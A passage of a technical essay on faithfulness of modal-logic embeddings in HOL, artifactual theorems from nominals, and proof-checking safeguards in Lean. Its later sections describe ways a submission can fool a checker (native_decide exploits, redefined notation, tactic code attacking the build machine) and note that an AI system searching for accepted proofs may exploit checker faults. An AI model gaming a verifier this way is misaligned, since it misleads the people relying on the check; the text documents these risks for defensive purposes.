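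The language still has no separate term for every world, since there are only countably many terms and there can be more worlds than that. But it can quantify over atoms, which in a standard model amounts to quantifying over worlds. The claim that each world is isolated, for example, has a counterpart in the modal language:

```
∀p. atom p ⊃ ¬ somewhere (p ∧ ◇¬p)
```

This follows from collapse by substituting p for φ, and no nominal is needed. In a standard model it means that no world other than w is accessible from w. It is also true in the two-world model above, but the only atom there is the proposition true at both worlds. No formula of the language is true at just one of the two worlds, so the language cannot distinguish them.

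If we care only about standard models, it does not matter whether a proof uses nominals. Without them, the language can still express claims about single worlds, and the proofs that a ban would exclude have true conclusions. Using nominals makes a difference only for general models that lack some atoms, and Henkin models of HOL are not among these.

### A sentence true in every model of the host

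Nominals can also yield new conclusions in the modal language itself. Benzmüller's example, mentioned in the first section, is the sentence that every world lies in an atom:

```
(∃p. atom p ∧ p) = ⊤
```

The host proves it by choosing a nominal as the witness:

```
1.  let w be any world, and let p be λu. u = w
2.  p is true at w, so p is true somewhere
3.  "elsewhere p" is false at w                because p is true only at w
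4.  p is an atom                               from 2 and 3
5.  some atom is true at w                     from 2 and 4
```

Benzmüller also describes an object-language general model in which the sentence is false at every world. Its worlds are the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and every world is accessible from every world. There is one individual, and no property is positive. The admissible propositions are those whose truth at a sequence depends only on its first n digits, for some n. For example, "The third digit is 1" is admissible, but "Every digit is 0" is not, because it is true at only one sequence and no finite number of digits determines a whole sequence.

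This model has no atoms. Let p be any admissible proposition that is true at a sequence w, and suppose its truth depends only on the first n digits. Let q be the proposition that p is true and digit n + 1 differs from digit n + 1 of w. Then q is admissible and false at w. Changing digit n + 1 of w gives a sequence at which p and q are both true. So "elsewhere p" is true at w, with q as the ψ in its definition, and p is not an atom.

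Benzmüller also uses symmetry to show, as the argument requires, that the modal language cannot define a proposition outside this collection. A flip exchanges 0 and 1 at some chosen positions in every sequence. It leaves accessibility unchanged and maps admissible propositions to admissible ones. Suppose a formula mentions only propositions that depend on the first n digits. Flips at positions after n don't change those propositions, so they don't change the set of worlds where the formula is true. If two sequences agree on their first n digits, one of these flips turns one into the other, so the formula has the same truth value at both. Its truth therefore depends only on the first n digits, as required.

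Properties and objects of higher type need a similar restriction. Benzmüller admits one if there is a position after which no flip changes it, and if everything it applies to meets the same condition. Abraham Fraenkel and Andrzej Mostowski developed this kind of construction in set theory. Benzmüller has checked the propositional part of the model in Isabelle/HOL and Lean, but has only a written proof for the higher types.

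He also proves a soundness theorem for these models. Roughly, if a HOL proof uses only terms of the modal language as propositions and properties, its conclusion is true in every object-language general model of its premises. Every HOL proof of the separating sentence therefore uses some term from outside the language. Björn Lindheim, working with AI agents, has since defined a calculus for the modal language in Lean and proved it sound and complete for object-language general models with at least one individual. The separating sentence cannot be derived in this calculus, so it is an artifactual theorem of the embedding relative to the calculus.

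No finite model could have shown this. With finitely many worlds, only finitely many admissible propositions are true at w. Their conjunction is admissible and true at w. It is also an atom, because for any admissible proposition, either that proposition or its negation is already one of the conjuncts, so no admissible proposition can split the conjunction.

The model of sequences does not satisfy the axioms of the ontological argument, because collapse fails in it. For example, "the third digit is 1" is true at some worlds but necessary at none. Lindheim fixed this by making each world accessible only from itself, so that □φ has the same truth value as φ and collapse holds. The separating sentence remains false because the definition of an atom doesn't mention accessibility. He proved that the modified model satisfies the axioms of one of the two repaired versions of Gödel's 1970 argument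 that Benzmüller and Scott studied. Nobody knows whether such a model exists for the other version.

### The missing clause in a completeness theorem

A theorem seems to rule such sentences out. In their 2009 report and again in the 2013 journal article, Benzmüller and Paulson proved that a modal formula is true in all models of a certain class if and only if its encoding is true in all Henkin models of the host. Their modal language has quantifiers over individuals and propositions but not over properties. Each modal model in the class has a collection of propositions that contains every proposition the language can define from its members.

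The proof of each direction turns a countermodel of one kind into a countermodel of the other. To get a modal model from a Henkin model, one keeps the worlds, the individuals and the entire collection of propositions. This direction is unproblematic, and it shows that the host's models do not refute anything true in all the modal models.

The other direction bears on conservativity. It starts from a modal model in which a formula fails and uses that model's collection of propositions as the Henkin model's predicates on worlds. The result may not be a Henkin model, because a Henkin model must contain every nominal and a modal model need not. Benzmüller and Paulson write that the result is easily seen to be a Henkin model, but Benzmüller now notes that the theorem omits a condition the construction needs, which is that the modal model's collection of propositions must be that of some Henkin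 model of HOL. The collection must contain the nominals and everything HOL can define from its members.

He leaves open whether this direction might hold without the clause. It does not, as one can see from a formula that needs neither equality nor properties:

```
◇⊤ ⊃ ∃p. (◇p ∧ ∀q. (□(p ⊃ q) ∨ □(p ⊃ ¬q)))
```

The formula means that if any world is accessible, then some possible p is so specific that every q is either true at all accessible p-worlds or false at all of them. This is true in every Henkin model. If v is an accessible world and p is "being world v", then v is the only p-world, and each q is either true or false there. But the formula is false in the model of sequences, where every world is accessible and, for every possible p, some admissible q is true at some p-worlds and false at others. By the symmetry argument, the model of sequences belongs to the class in Benzmüller and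 Paulson's theorem. So a formula that is true in all the host's models is false in a modal model of that class.

Benzmüller and Paulson recognized the embedding's extra expressive power and listed nominals among the operators that one could add to it. An earlier version of the embedding excluded terms that introduce a dependence on worlds, but they dropped this restriction because it complicated the definitions and their theorem did not need it. They also defined a narrower class of modal models in which every world lies in an atom, the condition that the separating sentence expresses, but they stated the theorem for the wider class. The versions for propositional and first-order modal logic hold without this condition because those logics do not quantify over propositions.

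### Is a proof with nominals good enough?

Proofs with nominals contain no error. HOL is sound, so their conclusions are true in every model of the host, standard or Henkin, and for some purposes that is enough. If propositions are simply sets of possible worlds, then every set of worlds is a proposition, including the set that contains only w, and the standard models are the intended ones. On this view, a calculus that cannot derive the separating sentence is too weak.

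But it is not enough to show that a conclusion follows from the axioms in the modal logic. In the host, an axiom about every property also covers properties such as "being at v", and someone may accept the axiom without meaning it to cover these. This matters in the second repaired version of Gödel's argument, where a property that nothing has at any world does not count as implying anything, and a thing need not have the properties that count as its essences. Using nominals, Benzmüller proves from the axioms of this version that there is only one world, provided every world is accessible from itself.

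Suppose that v and w are different worlds and that x has necessary existence at w. If v is accessible from w, the property "being x at w" is an essence of x at w, so by necessary existence something must have it at v, which is impossible. If v is not accessible from w, no world accessible from w contains anything with the property "being at v", so this property vacuously implies every property of x and is an essence of x at w. Something must then have it at every world accessible from w, including w itself, which is also impossible.

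So if there are at least two worlds, nothing has necessary existence in any of them. Necessary existence is positive by axiom, so its complement, which everything has, is not positive. But either "being at v" or "not being at v" is positive, and each implies the complement, because everything has it. The complement is therefore also positive, which is a contradiction.

The last step assumes that either "being at v" or "not being at v" is a positive property. Someone who accepts the axiom because one of any two opposite qualities seems better could reasonably deny that it applies to this pair. The two-world model from earlier in this section also satisfies this version's axioms, so the axioms do not imply that there is only one world unless properties of this kind exist.

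Nominals can also change which axioms a result seems to need. In this version, the theorem "if a God-like being possibly exists, then one necessarily exists" follows from the single-world argument using only the axiom that necessary existence is positive and the reflexivity of accessibility. Benzmüller's proof without nominals does not need reflexivity, but it uses an axiom about conjunctions of positive properties, the axiom about complements, and the axiom that whatever a positive property implies is positive. The shorter list of axioms is somewhat misleading, because the proof with nominals also assumes comprehension for conditions about particular worlds, an assumption that belongs to the host's logic and is not listed among the argument's axioms.

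Benzmüller later replaced two proofs that used nominals, and one of them belongs to the same version. His first proof that all essences of x coincide relied on there being only one world. The later proof replaces a property tied to one world with a constant property, which belongs to everything if a certain z has φ and to nothing otherwise. The single-world theorem cannot be replaced in this way because the modal language cannot state it.

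Searching for a countermodel does not show whether a nominal is needed. Nitpick, the model finder that Benzmüller uses with Isabelle/HOL, searches finite standard models, which contain every nominal. Any statement proved with nominals is true in all these models. A countermodel to the modal reading would have to leave out some nominals, so Nitpick cannot find one even if one exists.

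## Proving faithfulness in advance, restricting the prover, and replaying proofs

One way to connect a checked proof with the intended logic is to search it for nominals, as Benzmüller's program does, but users have to repeat the search for every new proof. Other ways are to prove in advance that an encoding gives every formula the right truth conditions, to let the prover use only the axioms and rules of the intended logic, or to rebuild the finished proof step by step in a calculus for that logic.

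### Checking that two embeddings agree

Shallow embeddings suit automatic provers, and deep embeddings follow the textbook definitions closely enough for a reader to compare them line by line. If the two embeddings always give a formula the same truth value, a user can prove the formula in the shallow one and rely on the deep one for its meaning. In 2025 Benzmüller had Isabelle/HOL prove that they agree in this way for propositional modal logic. As far as he knows, nobody had automated such a proof before.

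His deep embedding defines truth at a world w of a model ⟨W, R, V⟩, which consists of the worlds, the accessibility relation and the valuation. He links it to two shallow embeddings, which differ in how much of the model a formula takes as input. In the maximal one, a formula is a function of W, R, V and w. In the minimal one, which is the version from the first section, it is a function of w alone. R and V are then constants of the host, and every object of a certain host type counts as a world. Here is □φ in all three:

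```
deep:      ⟨W,R,V⟩, w ⊨ □φ   iff   ⟨W,R,V⟩, v ⊨ φ for every v in W with R w v
maximal:   □φ  :=  λW R V w. ∀v. W v ⟶ R w v ⟶ φ W R V v
minimal:   □φ  :=  λw. ∀v. R w v ⟶ φ v
```

The extra inputs make formulas longer and proof search harder. In the maximal version, Isabelle's automatic search proved 34 of the 38 test statements from the first section, two fewer than in the minimal version.

A mapping function translates trees into shallow formulas, with one clause for each constructor:

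```
max(a)      =  a                     for each atomic sentence a
max(¬φ)     =  ¬ max(φ)
max(φ ⊃ ψ)  =  max(φ) ⊃ max(ψ)
max(□φ)     =  □ max(φ)
```

The connectives on the left build trees, and those on the right are the shallow operations with the same names. A second function, min, does the same for the minimal embedding. The faithfulness theorems are then:

```
(1)  For all W, R, V and every w in W:
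       ⟨W,R,V⟩, w ⊨ φ            iff   max(φ) W R V w
(2)  For the host's constants R and V and every w:
       ⟨all worlds,R,V⟩, w ⊨ φ   iff   min(φ) w
```

The proof is by induction on φ. For □φ, we may assume that (1) holds for φ at every world. The tree □φ is true at w if φ is true at every accessible v in W. By the assumption, this means that max(φ) W R V v is true for each such v, which is the definition of max(□φ) W R V w. The other cases are shorter, and in Isabelle the whole proof is an instruction to use induction followed by a call to a general-purpose tactic.

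In both theorems φ ranges over trees, so neither theorem covers functions from worlds to truth values that no tree maps to, such as most nominals. They also don't cover an axiom that a user assumes "for every φ" of the shallow type. The faulty encoding of KH used a shallow embedding that satisfies (2), but the theorem didn't cover its axiom.

### Individuals and uncountable domains

*First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) extends the method to a language with ∃x and relations between individuals. All worlds in a model share one domain of individuals. Benzmüller and Kirchner also put the minimal embedding into a locale, an Isabelle context whose theorems hold for every choice of its parameters. Theorem (2) covers only one R and one V because the host can't quantify over its own constants, and the locale removes this restriction.

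The new quantifier causes a difficulty. The minimal embedding represents variables by natural numbers, and one of its parameters is an assignment g that gives each number an individual. "There is an x" then means that there is a suitable number. For a relation symbol r with interpretation I, the formula ∃x. r(x, x) becomes

```
λw. ∃n. I r w (g n) (g n)
```

There are only countably many numbers, so if the domain is uncountable, like the reals, every g leaves some individuals without a number. Suppose only one individual c stands in the relation r to itself at w, and c has no number. Then ∃x. r(x, x) is true at w in the deep embedding and false in the minimal one. One can still prove by induction that the two embeddings agree, but only if the deep quantifier is restricted to individuals that have numbers.

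Benzmüller and Kirchner get around this with a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. It states that every model has a countable part in which each formula keeps its truth value. The construction goes as follows:

1. Start with a countable set of individuals and a countable set of worlds from the model.
2. Whenever ∃y. φ is true at a chosen world for chosen individuals, add one individual that makes φ true.
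3. Whenever ◇φ is true at a chosen world for chosen individuals, add one accessible world where φ is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the enlarged sets, and take everything that some round adds.

There are countably many formulas, and each has finitely many free variables, so every round adds only countably many things. The result contains a witness for every true ∃ and ◇ claim about its own members, and an induction on formulas shows that every formula about those members keeps its truth value. In the example, c must enter the set in the first round because nothing else makes r(x, x) true at w.

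This leads to a theorem without the restriction:

```
φ is true in every model   iff   min(φ) is true for every choice of W, R, I and g
```

For the left-to-right direction, each choice of parameters gives a model whose domain consists of the individuals with numbers. For the other direction, take any model and any world w in it. Choose a countable part of the model that contains w and the values of φ's free variables, and choose g so that every individual in this part has a number. Since min(φ) is true for these parameters, φ is true at w in the part, and therefore also in the full model.

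The theorem lets Benzmüller and Kirchner prove the distribution axiom in the minimal embedding and transfer it to the deep one in a single line. But the preparation took much more work than in the propositional case. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem alone needs about 350 lines. Translating ∃x. φ also involves replacing x inside φ. If we replace x with y in ∃y. r(x, y) without renaming the bound y, we get ∃y. r(y, y), which has a different meaning. So they also had to formalise the renaming of bound variables.

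### Agreement is not a derivation

Both embeddings define truth in models, and making the same mistake in both doesn't affect whether they agree. If someone wrote R v w instead of R w v in every definition of □, the same induction would still prove that the embeddings agree.

The choice of a single domain is a more realistic example. It makes the Barcan formula valid:

```
∀x. □φ ⊃ □∀x. φ
```

Suppose instead that domains may vary, that a is the only individual at w, and that an accessible world v contains another individual b. If a has a property at every accessible world but b lacks it at v, the Barcan formula is false at w. So if the intended logic allows varying domains, the formula is an artifactual theorem of all three embeddings, even though they agree perfectly with one another. Benzmüller and Kirchner leave varying domains to future work.

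They describe their result as a semantic bridge and contrast it with a completeness proof for a calculus. We need both to conclude that a derivation exists, and the HOLMS library supplies the completeness proof for K.

Neither faithfulness result covers the ontological argument, because neither result's language quantifies over propositions or properties. As we saw, nominals are harmless in these languages anyway.

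### Artifactual theorems in object theory

Some encodings use a model with much more structure than the theory describes, and the host can prove things about that extra structure. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017) had to deal with this in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory*, when they encoded Zalta's object theory in Isabelle/HOL.

Object theory distinguishes two ways of having a property. Ordinary objects exemplify their properties, and abstract objects can also encode properties. Sherlock Holmes, for instance, encodes being a detective, because the stories describe him as one, but does not exemplify it. For every condition on properties, the theory has an axiom stating that some abstract object encodes exactly the properties that meet the condition.

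The encoding uses a model that Peter Aczel proposed. In it, an abstract object is a set of properties, and it encodes the properties in the set. The model also assigns each abstract object a proxy, a simple item to which properties can apply. The object exemplifies a property if the property applies to its proxy.

Isabelle can therefore prove the following for every abstract object x:

```
x encodes F   iff   F ∈ x
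```

Kirchner and colleagues give this as their example of an artifactual theorem. It is true of the model, but object theory does not include the claim that abstract objects are sets.

The sign ∈ makes this one easy to spot, but others might be harder. An earlier model by Dana Scott amounts to an Aczel model in which all abstract objects share a proxy. In an encoding built on that model, the host would prove that any two abstract objects exemplify the same properties. This sentence uses only the vocabulary of object theory, but the theory doesn't prove it, because it is false in Aczel models where two abstract objects have different proxies.

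### Confining proofs to a layer

Kirchner and colleagues avoid artifactual theorems by dividing their development into layers. They first define the model and the meaning of each expression in HOL. They then derive the axioms and basic rules of object theory from these definitions, as HOL theorems. All later proofs may use these axioms and rules but not the definitions. The proof of the ∈ statement visibly breaks this restriction, because its text includes an instruction for Isabelle to unfold the model's definitions.

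Isabelle's automatic tools usually work by unfolding definitions, so the restriction takes away most of their help. To replace some of that help, Kirchner and colleagues wrote proof methods for the upper layer, including a prover for propositional tautologies. The resulting formal proofs correspond almost one to one to Zalta's written proofs, and some are shorter.

Benzmüller tried the same restriction on a small scale with modal logic. He let the automatic provers use only modus ponens and the three propositional axiom schemata. They proved φ ⊃ φ and two other schemata but failed on a fourth. Isabelle could prove that one once it could use the definitions.

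The layers were useful when Kirchner and colleagues found a contradiction. Suppose there is a property K that a thing exemplifies if and only if it encodes some property it does not exemplify. By the axiom for abstract objects, some object a encodes K and no other property. If a exemplifies K, then it encodes a property it does not exemplify. That property must be K, since a encodes no other, so a does not exemplify K. But if a does not exemplify K, then it encodes a property it does not exemplify, so it exemplifies K.

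This paradox was already known, and object theory blocked it by banning encoding claims from the terms that define properties. But in a version from October 2016, the ban did not cover encoding claims inside a description such as "the y such that y is x and y encodes a property that it does not exemplify". Kirchner and colleagues couldn't derive the usual rule for property terms that contain such descriptions. When they assumed the rule, they could prove a contradiction in the upper layer, from the principles of object theory alone. So the fault was in the theory, not in how they had encoded it, and a revision of the axioms has since removed it.

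### What a layer leaves open

Forbidding a proof from citing certain facts does not by itself control which terms it may substitute. Kirchner's master's thesis, *Theory Thesis*, describes an early attempt by Benzmüller to encode object theory in HOL. The encoding excluded the dangerous property terms from the encoded language, but a user could build an equivalent term directly in HOL and derive a contradiction with it. Kirchner therefore gave object theory its own kind of λ-term, separate from HOL's. HOL still accepts the dangerous terms, but the rule that would make them behave like K cannot be derived for them.

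Kirchner and colleagues write that only theorems of object theory are derivable in the upper layer, which would close every route to a non-theorem, but they base this on how they built the layer and do not prove it. They had not yet investigated conservativity, that is, whether object theory proves every formula whose encoding HOL proves. A proof of conservativity would have to rule out terms like the exotic ones described earlier, because the upper layer still uses HOL's own functions and quantifiers.

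Isabelle's kernel does not enforce the boundary between layers either. If an AI writes the proofs, someone has to check that none of them unfolds the model's definitions.

### Replaying a proof in a calculus

Replay produces a second proof, made of steps in an explicit calculus. In 2017 Annika Kanckos and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo published derivations of several variants of Gödel's argument, written by hand in a natural deduction calculus for modal logic. Every line is a modal formula, so a term like λu. u = w cannot occur. But writing derivations by hand is slow, and a person can make mistakes that a program would catch.

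Taprogge, Blanqui and Steen automate replay for Leo-III, a program that searches for proofs in HOL, in *Formal Verification of Proofs from Automated Theorem Provers for Higher-Order Logic* (2026). Leo-III prints a list of intermediate results but leaves out many details. Taprogge et al. extended it to write a script for Lambdapi, a proof checker based on the λΠ-calculus modulo rewriting, which is the host calculus in Assaf's theorem.

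Lambdapi represents a HOL proposition p as an object and its proofs as terms of the type π p. Two rewrite rules connect HOL's "if … then" and "for all" with Lambdapi's function types:

```
π (p ⇒ q)         ↪   π p → π q
π (∀ (λx. p x))   ↪   Πx, π (p x)
```

By the first rule, a proof of p ⇒ q is a function that turns proofs of p into proofs of q. Leo-III assumes that the statement to be proved is false and looks for a contradiction. Its script follows the same argument, with a small lemma for each step and the contradiction as the last lemma.

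A single step of Leo-III may combine a rule of its calculus with changes that the program makes silently. For example, if f and g are functions that take two arguments, and L is some other statement, Leo-III can go directly from the first line below to the last:

```
f x = g x  ∨  L                        given
f x y = g x y  ∨  L                    apply both functions to y
g x y = f x y  ∨  L                    swap the sides of the equation
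L  ∨  g x y = f x y                    swap the two alternatives
```

Only the second line comes from a rule of the calculus. The script has to justify all three changes, so much of the effort goes into working out which silent changes Leo-III made. The extension adds about 5,500 lines to a program of 38,500.

We need a theorem about the encoding to read the accepted script as a HOL proof. Taprogge and colleagues use the HOL encoding from Lambdapi's standard library. Émilie Grienenberger proved this encoding correct, and her result still applies because they add no rewrite rules.

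They tested the program on 3,951 problems with a 60-second limit for each. The ordinary version of Leo-III solved 1,803, and the extended version produced scripts for 1,784. These contain 35,578 steps, of which Lambdapi checked 28,512, or about 80 per cent. The scripts introduce the remaining steps as axioms. Lambdapi accepted every script, but this establishes the final result only if the script contains no such axiom. Because the 80 per cent is a share of steps, it does not show how many proofs were checked in full. Checking took 0.76 seconds per script on average.

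The work also exposed errors in Leo-III, including a fault in one rule that could have led to unsound steps.

In this project the intended logic is HOL. Leo-III can also handle modal logics by translating them into HOL with a shallow embedding. Replaying such a proof in Lambdapi would confirm that it is a correct HOL proof of the translated formula, but not that it stays within the modal language, because a nominal would pass the check like any other HOL term. Ruling that out requires replaying the proof in a modal calculus. Taprogge and colleagues plan to cover the translated logics in future work.

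### One theorem, three methods

Benzmüller proves the following theorem of K twice, and his two proofs show how the methods differ:

```
□P ⊃ (◇Q ⊃ ◇(P ∧ Q))
```

In words, if P is necessary and Q is possible, then P and Q are possible together. After unfolding the definitions of the minimal embedding, the host has to prove this for every w:

```
(∀v. R w v ⟶ P v) ⟶ (∃v. R w v ∧ Q v) ⟶ (∃v. R w v ∧ P v ∧ Q v)
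```

Automatic provers can prove this easily. If Q is true at an accessible world, P is true there too, because P is true at every accessible world. The original formula is then true in all models by the faithfulness theorem, so it is derivable in K by completeness. But the proof is about worlds and doesn't give the derivation in K.

Benzmüller's other proof uses only the propositional calculus, necessitation, distribution and the principle K◇, which is □(φ ⊃ ψ) ⊃ (◇φ ⊃ ◇ψ). A proof from these principles can go like this:

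```
1.  P ⊃ (Q ⊃ (P ∧ Q))                      propositional tautology
2.  □(P ⊃ (Q ⊃ (P ∧ Q)))                   from 1 by necessitation
3.  □P ⊃ □(Q ⊃ (P ∧ Q))                    from 2 by distribution
4.  □(Q ⊃ (P ∧ Q)) ⊃ (◇Q ⊃ ◇(P ∧ Q))       K◇
5.  □P ⊃ (◇Q ⊃ ◇(P ∧ Q))                   from 3 and 4
```

K◇ itself follows from the tautology (φ ⊃ ψ) ⊃ (¬ψ ⊃ ¬φ) by necessitation and two uses of distribution, since ◇ abbreviates ¬□¬.

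Each line that Isabelle checks in the shallow embedding is still a HOL statement about functions from worlds to truth values. We can read the proof as a derivation in K because it cites only rules of K and substitutes only modal formulas. To replay the proof, we would expand lines 1, 4 and 5 into axioms and single rule applications and give the result to a small checker for K, like the one described earlier for GL.

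| Method | What we learn about the theorem | What has to be right | Work for a new logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement of embeddings, with completeness | K derives it | The deep definitions, both proofs and the host | New faithfulness and completeness proofs |
| Restricted layer | A derivation in K that we can read off the host proof | The host, and the limits on facts and substitutions | Deriving the rules and building new automation |
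| Replay in K | The derivation itself | The small checker | A checker, and a program or person to write derivations |

All three methods succeed for this theorem, but the results are mixed for the separating sentence from the ontological argument, which states that every world lies in an atom. If we add quantifiers over propositions to the deep embedding and let them range over all functions from worlds to truth values, the sentence is valid in both the deep and shallow embeddings, so a faithfulness proof would not reveal the problem. If we instead let the deep quantifiers range over any collection that contains everything the modal language can define, the sentence is no longer valid in the deep embedding, and the faithfulness proof must fail. A replay in Lindheim's calculus also fails because the calculus does not derive the sentence, and so does a prover that can use only the rules of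 that calculus and substitute only modal terms.

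## What axiom reports and independent checkers show

Anyone who relies on a faithfulness theorem, or on a search for nominals, takes for granted that the kernel was right to accept the proof. Two conditions have to hold before an accepted proof tells us anything about the intended logic:

```
1.  The checker accepts a proof of ⟦φ⟧.
2.  The host logic proves ⟦φ⟧.           if the checker works correctly
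3.  The intended logic proves φ.         if the encoding is conservative
```

Neither condition implies the other. A conservativity theorem is about the relation between two logics, not the program that checks the proofs. A kernel with an error that lets it accept a proof of a contradiction will also accept a proof of every encoded formula, however good the encoding is. Conversely, an error-free LF checker accepts modal collapse from the faulty constant `nec`, because collapse follows from that signature.

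Lean users have several tools for checking a proof after it compiles, and nearly all of them test the step from line 1 to line 2.

### What an axiom report lists

The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, prints the axioms on which the theorem depends. Lean goes through the theorem's statement and proof term, then through every definition and lemma they mention, and collects the axioms it meets on the way. For most mathematics in Lean, the list contains at most these three:

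```
propext:            (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound:         r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
Classical.choice:   Nonempty α → α
```

Lean's `propext` axiom makes equivalent propositions equal. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal in a quotient, which is a type built by treating related objects as the same. For example, one can build the rational numbers from pairs of integers by relating (1, 2) to (2, 4), and `Quot.sound` makes the two resulting fractions equal. `Classical.choice` produces a member of a type given only that the type has one. Lean's library uses this axiom to derive excluded middle.

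*Validating a Lean Proof*, the guide to proof checking in the Lean Language Reference, calls these three axioms standard and benign. Any other entry needs an explanation. The entry `sorryAx` means that the theorem or something it depends on is unfinished, since `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Check marks in Lean's editor don't rule this out, because they appear beside a proved theorem even if a lemma it cites is incomplete. An axiom added by the user also appears in the list, and the theorem can then be trusted only as far as that axiom can.

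Another kind of entry in an axiom report shows that the proof used native evaluation. Normally the kernel does the calculations in a proof itself. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program, and adds the result as an axiom. This is much faster, but the proof then depends on the compiler and on every place where a library replaces a definition with faster code.

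While testing a code review tool with GPT-5.6, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found that a Lean function for cutting pieces out of a text gave one result by its logical definition and another when compiled (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). This contradiction let them prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor showed check marks. The kernel had made no mistake, and the axiom report contained a fourth entry, whose name included `native_decide`. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the researchers reported it and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days.

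An extra axiom can also be legitimate. Adams (2016), in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, examines the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use for oranges. The proof needs around 23,000 non-linear inequalities, and proving them took about 5,000 hours of processing in some 600 parallel sessions of the proof assistant HOL Light. The project effectively assumes the inequalities as a single axiom, after a special routine has checked that the other sessions proved them. Anyone deciding whether to accept this axiom has to examine that routine.

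### A clean report for a bad encoding

We can put the faulty necessitation rule into Lean as part of a deep embedding. Here `Derives Γ A` means that formula A has a derivation from the list of assumptions Γ:

```
inductive Fm where
  | atom : Nat → Fm
  | imp  : Fm → Fm → Fm
  | box  : Fm → Fm

inductive Derives : List Fm → Fm → Prop where
  | hyp  {Γ A}   : Derives (A :: Γ) A
  | impI {Γ A B} : Derives (A :: Γ) B → Derives Γ (.imp A B)
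  | nec  {Γ A}   : Derives Γ A → Derives Γ (.box A)

theorem collapse (A : Fm) : Derives [] (.imp A (.box A)) :=
  .impI (.nec .hyp)
```

Modus ponens and the axioms of K would be additional constructors, but this proof doesn't need them. It is the same three-line derivation of collapse as in LF. Lean's report on the theorem reads "'collapse' does not depend on any axioms", whereas most theorems in the library depend on at least one.

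The report is correct because Lean treats the three rules as part of the definition of `Derives`, and definitions are not axioms. If we had introduced the same rules with Lean's `axiom` command, the report would have listed `nec` by name, but a reader would still have had to look up the rule and notice that its premise should allow no assumptions.

A proof that substitutes a nominal can have an equally clean report. This is the argument from the first section that collapse isolates every world, in a shallow embedding:

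```
theorem isolated {W : Type} (R : W → W → Prop)
    (collapse : ∀ φ : W → Prop, ∀ w, φ w → ∀ v, R w v → φ v) :
    ∀ w v, R w v → v = w :=
  fun w v h => collapse (fun u => u = w) w rfl v h
```

The last line substitutes "being world w" for φ. The comprehension this step needs is built into Lean's logic and is not an axiom, so the report doesn't list it. The report also omits collapse, because here it is a hypothesis of the theorem. The report lists the Gödel axioms that a proof uses if someone declares them with `axiom` but not if someone states them as hypotheses, and the choice between the two is a matter of style.

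An axiom's presence in the axiom report is also weak evidence that an encoding is wrong. `Classical.choice` matters if a user reads Lean's own "or" constructively, but not if the theorem is that a derivation exists and the host is Σ₁-sound.

### Honest and malicious submissions

How many checks a proof needs depends partly on where it came from. Lean's guide calls a submission honest if its author is trying to produce a valid proof. An honest submission may contain mistakes, including in the programs that build the proof, but no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. A malicious submission is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the computer. The guide puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

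The same precautions are needed whether or not an AI model intends to deceive, because a system that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a fault in the checker instead of a proof.

The Lean Language Reference describes four checks, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What can still get past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check marks in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs of this theorem and faulty tactics | Unfinished lemmas and added axioms |
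| Axiom report | Catches unfinished lemmas and added axioms | Code that adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
| lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | Corrupted files, code that changes the meaning of the statement, attacks on the computer |
| Comparator | Compares the result with a trusted statement and runs untrusted code in a sandbox | Errors in the kernel, the sandbox, Comparator itself or the trusted statement |

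A Lean file can be used to attack the computer that builds it, because tactics are programs. Building the file runs its code, which can do whatever the user's account allows. If that code replaces the checking tools, later checks with them are worthless.

### A true theorem that looks false

Code can also change the meaning of a statement without changing its appearance. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example. The first line locally redefines + on natural numbers as multiplication. The second proves 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because it means 1 times 0 is 0. The theorem passes the build, lean4checker and the axiom report, and Lean displays it as `1 + 0 = 0`.

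The kernel has again made no mistake, because it works with the operation that + stands for, not the sign itself. But once the local redefinition is out of scope, typing in the displayed formula gives a different and false statement. Freek Wiedijk called a system Pollack-consistent, after Robert Pollack, if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints. Adams treats misread displays as a separate risk from wrong formal statements and unsound inference. Such misreadings bear directly on Pollack's question "What theorem is it?"

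### Comparator

Comparator avoids the problem by comparing statements inside Lean and not on the screen. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, wrote it with advice from the organisers of the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematical problems. According to the documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, a check goes as follows:

1. The user writes the theorem in a file called Challenge, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and lists the permitted axioms, typically the standard three.
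2. The other party supplies a file called Solution, which contains the same theorem with a proof.
3. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can change, and exports the results to a simple format.
4. It checks that the statements agree, along with every definition they use.
5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It sends the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through a second kernel called nanoda.

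Rute's theorem would fail at step 4 if the Challenge file stated 1 + 0 = 0 with ordinary addition. The user must not build the Solution file before running Comparator, because code in the Solution file could alter the Challenge file.

Some challenges ask the submitter to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose we want to settle the Riemann hypothesis, so we ask for a proposition P and a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to P. We expect P to be "true" or "false", but a submitter can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial to prove. Comparator accepts this solution because P has the right type and the proof is correct. Its documentation says that solutions to such challenges always need a further check, possibly by a person.

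The same thing happens with the witnesses in a modal proof. Comparator can compare types, but in a shallow embedding "being world w" has the same type as any other proposition. The statement is written using the embedding, so the embedding has to be part of the trusted Challenge file. Comparator then checks that the Solution file uses the same embedding, including any flaws it has. Both `collapse` and `isolated` above would pass if the Challenge file contained the same definitions and statements.

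### Kernel errors in July and August 2026

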